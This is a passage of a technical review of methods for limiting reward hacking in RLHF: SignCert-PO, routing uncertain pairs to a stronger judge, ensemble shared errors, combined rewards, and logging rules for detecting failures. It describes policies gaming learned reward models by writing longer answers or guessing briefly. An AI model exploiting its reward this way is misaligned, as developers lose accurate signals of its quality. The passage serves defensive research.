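In the brief-tip example, the unadjusted advantages are +11 for the bad response and −1 for the good one. If D is 5 for both and t is 0.4, the flip distances are 2.2 and 0.2, and the adjusted advantages are +9 and +1. SignCert-PO would reinforce the good response instead of discouraging it, but would keep reinforcing the bad one, the reverse of what UARM would do. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets sign errors and that a large error in one score can flip the signs of other responses' advantages.

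When the flip distance is below t, the weight is negative, which reverses the update the reward model indicates. SignCert-PO sets t in each batch so that a chosen share of responses falls below it. This share was 40% in the main experiment.

This rule can reverse and greatly enlarge advantages near the group mean. With D = 5 and t = 0.4, an advantage of +0.01 becomes −1.99, while −0.01 becomes +1.99, so two responses that the reward model scores almost equally receive large, opposite updates. Setting negative weights to zero would avoid this, and would show whether reversing the updates helps more than ignoring these responses.

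### Results with SignCert-PO

Ono and colleagues tested the method with gold reward models. The table shows the percentage of the policy's responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference responses, with standard deviations over three seeds where available. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
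| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 60.0 ± 2.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 69.1 | 72.0 ± 4.2 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 90.0 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 36.0 ± 7.0 | 48.6 ± 2.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 ± 4.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

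The AlpacaFarm results are the most relevant to instruction following. Ordinary training made both policies worse than their starting points. SignCert-PO improved the smaller policy by about 11 points, but its 3-point gain with the larger one is within the variation between seeds.

The 39-point gap with Pythia 1B shrinks to about 6 points with early stopping, because Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% at its best point during training before it collapsed, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. A developer with a reliable evaluation during training would therefore have gained about 6 points from SignCert-PO, and a developer without one would have gained far more. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which a real developer can't observe. But SignCert-PO also did better under an unrelated judge, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, which preferred its summaries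 to the references 43.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Dr. GRPO's.

Most of the benefit came from discounting responses that scored close to the group mean. With Pythia 1B, a version that ignored the embeddings and used only |Aᵢ| reached 54.3%. This version achieved 33 of the 39 points gained, using only information that any ordinary reward model provides.

SignCert-PO did not help in every case:

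- On summaries with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it did no better than Dr. GRPO, and BSPO, a method that keeps the policy close to familiar responses, reached 78.3%.
- With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.
- With a reward model that had overfitted to 2.3 million generated pairs, SignCert-PO scored between 43% and 56%, depending on the tolerance, while Dr. GRPO scored 64%. These were single runs.

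A higher tolerance kept the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses, but this did not always produce a better policy. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the strictest setting raised the reward model's average accuracy during training from 66% to 72%, while the final win rate fell from 67% to 54%. The policy may have missed real improvements by staying where the reward model was reliable.

SignCert-PO adds almost no time to training, with each step taking 7.5 seconds with or without it. It doesn't need the reward model's training data, so it works with a downloaded reward model. Retraining the reward model on the policy's responses during the run also stopped the collapse. With Pythia 1B, this retraining raised Dr. GRPO to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it further to 62.3%, each in a single run.

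### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Reweighting can reduce the effect of a wrong score, but it adds no information about which response is better. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) get that information from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model too slow to judge every comparison during training.

Their 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts the difference in reward. Working with differences avoids the arbitrary offset in single scores. The uncertainty estimate is close to a Bayesian linear head applied to the pair:

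u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀH⁻¹φ).

Here φ is a set of 4,096 features computed from the pair's embedding, and H is built from the training pairs as in the Laplace approximation. A familiar pair has a u close to 1. Spectral normalisation also limits how much the reward model's last layer can stretch distances, to help identify unfamiliar pairs from their embeddings.

The routing rule has a single threshold:

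- If u is at or below the threshold, use the reward model's predicted difference.
- If u is above it, ask the judge. A preference for the first response counts as +2, a tie as 0, and a preference for the second as −2.

Each response's advantage is its average difference from the other responses in the group. In the brief-tip example, suppose the judge saw all three pairs that include the bad response and preferred the other response each time. The bad response's advantage would be −2, and the good response's would be about +3.3. Of the methods in this section, only routing could correct both errors, if u was high on those pairs and the judge was right.

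Xu and colleagues first tested the rule on existing pairs, using the same number of judge calls on randomly chosen pairs as a control. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors in content without being misled by style.

| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
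| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge gained 4.3 of the 5 points available. The number of calls slightly understates the extra time needed, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. The run that sent 9.2% of pairs took 245 seconds, compared with 208 for random pairs and 107 without a judge. The gain is good evidence that u identifies errors the judge can correct, although a control that sent the pairs with the smallest predicted differences would have been harder to beat.

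The gains were much smaller in policy training. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 19,500 UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each. The scores below are win rates on Arena-Hard and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and MT-Bench grades out of 10:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
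| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Routing added up to 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, where each score has a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge gave a lower score than training without a judge, even though the judge, DeepSeek-R1, is more accurate than the reward model. Either the results vary by a point or two between runs, or the judge's fixed values of +2 and −2 don't combine well with the reward model's differences. Routing uncertain pairs did better than routing random ones in every comparison on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

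Sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge required 21,363 calls. At the limit of 200 requests per minute, that would take at least 1.8 hours, while judging every pair would take at least 9.7 hours. The judge's verdicts could also be used as new training labels so that the reward model needs the judge less often later, but Xu and colleagues did not try this.

### Choosing between the methods

The choice depends on where the reward model makes its mistakes. If its highest scores are reliable but its middling ones are not, dropping or discounting the middling responses takes little compute and may be enough. If it gives its highest scores to bad responses, PF-PPO will keep them and SignCert-PO will usually leave them most of their weight. UARM could reduce the influence of these responses, but only if their intervals are wide. Routing can reverse their advantages, but it takes the most compute.

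| Method | What the developer needs | Extra cost during policy training | Evidence from trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UARM | Numeric ratings for training and calibration | Almost none | None |
| PF-PPO | True scores for a sample of responses, to choose a filter | Several responses per prompt, though PPO trains on only some of them | More code problems solved than with unfiltered PPO |
| SignCert-PO | A reward model with a linear head, and a trusted evaluation to set the tolerance | Almost none | Higher gold-model win rates in most settings |
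| Routing | A pairwise reward model with an uncertainty estimate, and a stronger judge | Judge calls on 7% to 18% of pairs | Small gains on instruction-following benchmarks |

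## How these methods fail and how failure shows

Most of the methods described so far work only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the reward is wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) assumes this explicitly, requiring that the expected error in the reward be no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Singha tested the method on grid worlds and simulated robots. With language models, the assumption fails when all the reward models make the same mistake, and it can become less accurate as the policy changes. Even when the estimate is good, too strong a penalty on uncertainty can do harm. The reward often keeps rising during these failures, so a developer needs other measurements to notice them.

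### Errors that all the reward models share

If all the members of an ensemble overrate the same feature, they agree on a score that is too high, and u stays low.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters using T5 language models, which are small and old by current standards. Two of their tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing helpful replies in conversation, used human comparisons. In the third, summarising news, the reward came from a model that judges whether the article supports the summary. Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in their pretraining seed or only in their fine-tuning seed. A larger T5 reward model scored the results.

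Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%.

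The difference was greater in PPO with a weak KL penalty. These are the larger model's scores for conversational replies, after training on the mean score of the smallest reward models:

| β | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Using different pretraining seeds postponed the decline but didn't prevent it, a less favourable result than Coste and colleagues had found with synthetic labels. Even this result may be too favourable, because the larger T5 model used for evaluation was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with T5.

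Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific flaws that had survived in policies trained with the more diverse ensembles:

| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | About half of the replies contained lists | About 8% of both chosen and rejected replies contained lists |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the overlap with the original post | Chosen summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more |
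| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | No comparisons, since the reward came from a consistency check |

The lists are the most worrying case because annotators had shown no preference for them, so a search of the preference data for biases would have missed the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. They expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness.

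Disagreement between the reward models increased during training, especially when β was low. A rise in average disagreement doesn't rule out a shared error, because the models' scores can differ more on many responses while all the models still reward lists.

### Five reward models that overrate length

Suppose a short answer has a true quality of 2 and a long one has a true quality of 1. All five members of an ensemble give the long answer about 3 extra points for its length:

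| Answer | True quality | Scores from the five members | Mean | Variance | Reward with a variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 2.0 − 0.005λ |
| Long | 1 | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.005 | 4.0 − 0.005λ |

The penalty is the same for both answers, so the long one leads by 2 points whatever the value of λ. Using the lowest score instead gives 1.9 and 3.9, so the lead is still 2 points.

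The members would probably differ a little in how much they overrate length. If their scores for the long answer were 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, the variance would be 0.025, and a λ above 100 would rank the short answer higher. But a λ of 100 would also subtract 25 points from any good answer whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty could also favour long answers, since the Samsung experiments found that responses with low uncertainty were often long.

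*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, from August 2026, shows why adding more members doesn't solve this. Write each member's error on a response as c + eᵢ, where c is common to all k members and eᵢ is its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the error in the mean score = Var(c) + Var(e)/k

expected disagreement = Var(e) × (k − 1)/k.

Adding members reduces only the second part of the error, and c does not affect the disagreement. With five members, Var(c) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.25, the error variance is 1.05 and the disagreement is 0.2. A five-member ensemble with Var(c) = 0 and Var(e) = 1 is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.2, even though its disagreement is higher, at 0.8.

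The paper also proves that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal c. If a response's true quality were one point higher and every member's error one point lower, every score would stay the same. Finding a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found that four judges reduced error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would have. If all the errors have equal variance, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalent for the four judges may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because the paper measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores looks the same as an error shared by all four.

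A further experiment used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge. Using the minimum score or penalising uncertainty gave results indistinguishable from those of the plain average. But the policy was tiny and only 3% of its answers were correct, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

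A shared error is visible when a feature of the responses moves far outside its range in the preference data while the ensemble's spread on those responses stays low. People can confirm the error by comparing responses with and without the feature. In the length example, the ensemble predicts that annotators will prefer the long answer 88% of the time, but annotators who choose according to true quality will prefer it only 27% of the time. The developer can add these comparisons to every member's training data. This won't help if the annotators also favour length for its own sake, in which case they need clearer instructions or pairs of similar length.

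Reward models from different pretraining runs or model families may share fewer errors. Tests on held-out pairs before training are unlikely to show whether they do.

### Penalties that block real improvements

A penalty on uncertainty can also be too strong. Suppose a familiar answer has a quality of 4 and all five members score it close to 4. The policy then produces a better answer, with a quality of 5, but in an unusual style that the members score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The mean is correct and the variance is 2.5. With any λ above 0.40, the better answer gets a lower reward than the familiar one. The same ensemble could give almost no penalty to a long answer that all its members overrate by a similar amount, so a single run can both over-penalise good answers and allow reward hacking.

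In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 test with the largest reward models and different pretraining seeds, the cautious rules lowered the win rate only slightly, from 90.0% for the mean to 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation and 88.3% for the minimum. With the smallest reward models, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean. Caution therefore seems more useful when the individual reward models are weak. It did more harm in the SignCert-PO experiments, where the strictest setting kept the reward model more accurate but produced a much worse policy.

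Excessive caution shows up as a low KL divergence, a low spread and an independent win rate that stops improving early. A weak reward model or a high β could produce the same pattern. To check whether λ is the cause, a developer can have people judge pairs that the mean and the penalised reward rank in opposite orders. If people usually agree with the mean, λ is too high. With 200 such pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 3.5 percentage points.

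### Does conservative training make reward hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained more cautiously offline, by keeping it closer to its reference, is more vulnerable to reward hacking when online training follows. The caution here comes from a higher β in DPO, not from a penalty on uncertainty.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 policy on UltraFeedback with a β of 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. The true measure of success was the share of correct answers. At each evaluation they calculated

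gap = reward / starting reward − accuracy / starting accuracy,

using absolute values in the denominators, and then added up the positive gaps over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of rising β.

Disagreement among Sahoo and colleagues' reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but their other measurements don't support their explanation. They propose that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and less like the reward models' training data, so the reward models disagree more and are easier to exploit. But the variety of the responses, measured by entropy, was nearly the same for all three policies, and the most conservative policy's responses were slightly closer to the training data. The appendix also derives that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the proposition it is supposed to prove, that entropy falls.

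The measure of hacking is unreliable too. With the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, possibly because the first evaluation found no correct answers. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a rise in accuracy from zero to 36% would produce a gap of that size. A large negative gap means that accuracy grew much faster than the reward, which is the opposite of reward hacking. The total leaves out negative gaps.

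The strength of the KL penalty in online training was also proportional to the β from offline training, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The paper tested only three values of β and reports no repeat runs, and three unrelated numbers would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

*Pessimism's Paradox* is therefore weak evidence that conservative training increases reward hacking, and it provides no evidence about the penalty coefficient λ. A better test would vary β only in the offline stage, repeat each run with several seeds, and report accuracy and reward separately. Until someone does this, a developer has no good reason to choose a low β as protection against reward hacking. But online training still needs monitoring even when β is high in the offline stage.

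### Adding an easy reward to a hard one

Many developers train on several rewards at once, such as correctness and brevity. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that combining rewards can ruin a policy even when each reward is sensible by itself. In one example, a small Qwen policy had to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4. After training on correctness alone, it worked out the answer in 205 tokens. After training on the sum of correctness and a brevity reward, it used only 8 tokens and gave the wrong answer, 1.

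A simplified version of their model explains how this happens. The policy can guess briefly or reason carefully. With either strategy, 10% of the responses are both short and correct. The rest of the guesses are short and wrong. The rest of the careful answers are long, and 90% of them are correct. Each reward is worth 1 point:

| Rule | Average reward for guessing | Average reward for reasoning |
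|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.20 | 1.01 |

Guessing is correct only 10% of the time and reasoning 91%, but the sum favours guessing because brevity is easier to achieve than correctness. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised GRPO without sampling noise then converges to guessing, even if the policy mostly reasons at the start. Their proof covers any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives more credit for one success than for none. This excludes the minimum, which avoids rewarding guesses in this example but also gives the policy no incentive to reason.

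Lowering the weight on brevity helps only up to a point. In the example, reasoning wins if the weight is below 0.9, the success rate of the long answers. On harder problems, where 20% of the long answers are correct, the weight would have to be below 0.2. This may explain why Li and colleagues found that a weight safe for one model size failed at another.

Their solution gives credit for the easier reward only when the response also earns the main one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 policy trained with this rule solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the sum of the rewards. Its responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. If the developer doesn't know which reward should be the main one, the method trains briefly on each and picks the one that changes the policy least.

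When a developer adds up scores for separate attributes, or adds a bonus for certainty, the policy may raise its total reward without writing better answers. A variance penalty could have a similar effect, since the policy can raise its reward by writing vague, familiar answers that all the reward models score similarly. Averaging an ensemble's scores is different, because all its members are meant to measure the same quality.

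This failure is easy to miss if the developer logs only the total reward, because the total rises. Logging each reward separately shows one rising while the other falls. Making one reward conditional on another is a good remedy when a program can check the main reward, as in these experiments on mathematics and code. When the main reward is a learned score for helpfulness, responses that the reward model overrates will also meet the condition.

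### Estimates that go out of date

An uncertainty estimator calculates u for each new response, but the relation between u and the reward model's errors can change as the policy changes. A threshold on u chosen at the start of training may then accept many more wrongly scored responses later, even if the values of u look the same.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeated the whole RLHF process four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and used it to train the 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. They ran most configurations with eight seeds.

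New labels helped a lot. In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and the score eventually became negative, but in the fourth round it stayed positive. The gap between the reward model and the gold model narrowed with each round, though only slightly after the third.

However, a new reward model also went out of date within a single round. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of its scores and the gold model's scores as the policy trained. In every round, the distributions became more alike while the policy approached the kind of response in the latest training data, then diverged again as it moved away. Wolf and colleagues did not study uncertainty estimates, but if the reward model's errors grow again during a round, a relation between u and error measured at the start of the round is unlikely to hold until the end.

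In their comparisons, training the new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Combining the reward models from different rounds gave no clear advantage over using the newest one alone, although combining them worked better when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

Restarting the policy from its original supervised checkpoint in each round was also safer than continuing from the previous policy. Policies trained further after severe overoptimisation rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. A developer who retrains the reward model should therefore also return to an earlier policy, and repeat the calibration tests on fresh labels before using u again.

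### What to log

No single measurement can distinguish all these failures. A developer should evaluate the policy throughout the run on a fixed set of prompts not used in training. Sahoo and colleagues recommend evaluating at least every 50 steps, which is practical for automatic measurements but not for human evaluation.

| Measurement | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Reward | Record the ensemble's mean, the uncertainty penalty and any other rewards separately |
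| Ensemble spread | Use the standard deviation of the margin between two responses to the same prompt, so that arbitrary offsets cancel |
| KL divergence | Measure it from the original reference policy, even if training later replaces the reference |
| Length and form | Count words, lists, refusals, repeated phrases and text copied from the prompt |
| Independent judge | Compare each response with the reference policy's response, in both orders |
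| Human win rate | Have people judge a sample of the same pairs without knowing which policy wrote which response |
| Checkable instructions | Record the pass rate on IFEval or a similar test |

One judge is not enough for open-ended tasks, even if it shares no training data with the reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Human comparisons are needed to show which judge, if either, is right.

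IFEval doesn't use a judge, so a policy can't raise its score by exploiting one. But the benchmark measures only a narrow part of instruction following, and a useless answer can pass it. A policy's IFEval score can also fall while its win rate under a judge rises, as happened in one of the ActiveUltraFeedback comparisons.

### Reading the measurements together

Here is an invented run in which the policy exploits a shared preference for length:

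| Step | Mean reward | Spread of the margin | KL (nats) | Words | Independent win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 150 | 50% | 62% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 6 | 165 | 58% | 64% |
| 400 | 1.3 | 0.53 | 14 | 210 | 61% | 63% |
| 600 | 1.7 | 0.52 | 25 | 290 | 59% | 58% |
| 800 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 39 | 380 | 54% | 52% |

After step 400, responses get much longer and the independent win rate and IFEval score fall, but the reward and the spread show no sign of a problem. The fall in win rate from 61% to 54% could be chance, since it is only 1.7 standard errors with 300 comparisons per checkpoint. The fall in IFEval from 63% to 52% is about 3.5 standard errors with 500 test prompts. The IFEval drop and the growth in length are good reason to stop the run and have people compare the checkpoints from steps 400 and 800.

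Other combinations point to other causes:

| Pattern | Likely failure | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and length rise, spread stays flat, win rate falls | Shared error | Collect comparisons that separate length from quality |
| Reward and spread rise, win rate falls | Overoptimisation that the ensemble partly detects | Return to an earlier checkpoint and raise λ or β |
| KL and spread stay low, win rate stops improving | Too much caution | Have people judge pairs that the penalty reverses, then lower λ if they agree with the mean |
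| Total reward rises, but one of its parts falls | An easy reward displacing a harder one | Make the easy reward conditional on the harder one |
| Low-u pairs contain more errors at each checkpoint | Outdated estimate | Label current responses and retrain the reward models |
| Judge's win rate rises, IFEval or human win rate falls | The policy is exploiting the judge's preferences too | Stop relying on that judge |
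| Reward, spread and human win rate all rise | Real improvement on unfamiliar responses | Continue, and label some of the uncertain responses |

These patterns suggest causes but don't prove them. For example, a shared error and an outdated estimate both produce mistakes on pairs with low u. If the mistakes disappear after the developer retrains the reward models on labels for current responses, the earlier training data were probably the problem. If all the retrained models still make the same mistakes, the cause is more likely the labels or the pretrained model that the reward models share.

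### When to stop

Since quality often peaks before the reward does, the developer should save checkpoints regularly and keep the best one. The most direct test is to compare each new checkpoint's responses with those of the best earlier one. If the new checkpoint wins fewer than 44% of 300 comparisons, its win rate is about two standard errors below parity. Stopping after two such results in a row is a reasonable rule, and the developer should set it before the run begins. Empty responses, mass refusals or a sudden collapse in the IFEval score justify stopping at once.

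A rising reward does not justify further training if the independent measurements have stopped improving. The spread between the reward models' scores can rise because the policy has found better responses that are unlike those in the reward models' training data, so a rising spread alone is not enough reason to stop.

The highest-scoring of many checkpoints usually looks better than it is, because its score is partly luck. Before using it, the developer should have people compare it with the reference policy on new prompts. If training has already gone on too long, the developer should correct the cause of the failure and then resume from this checkpoint or an earlier one.
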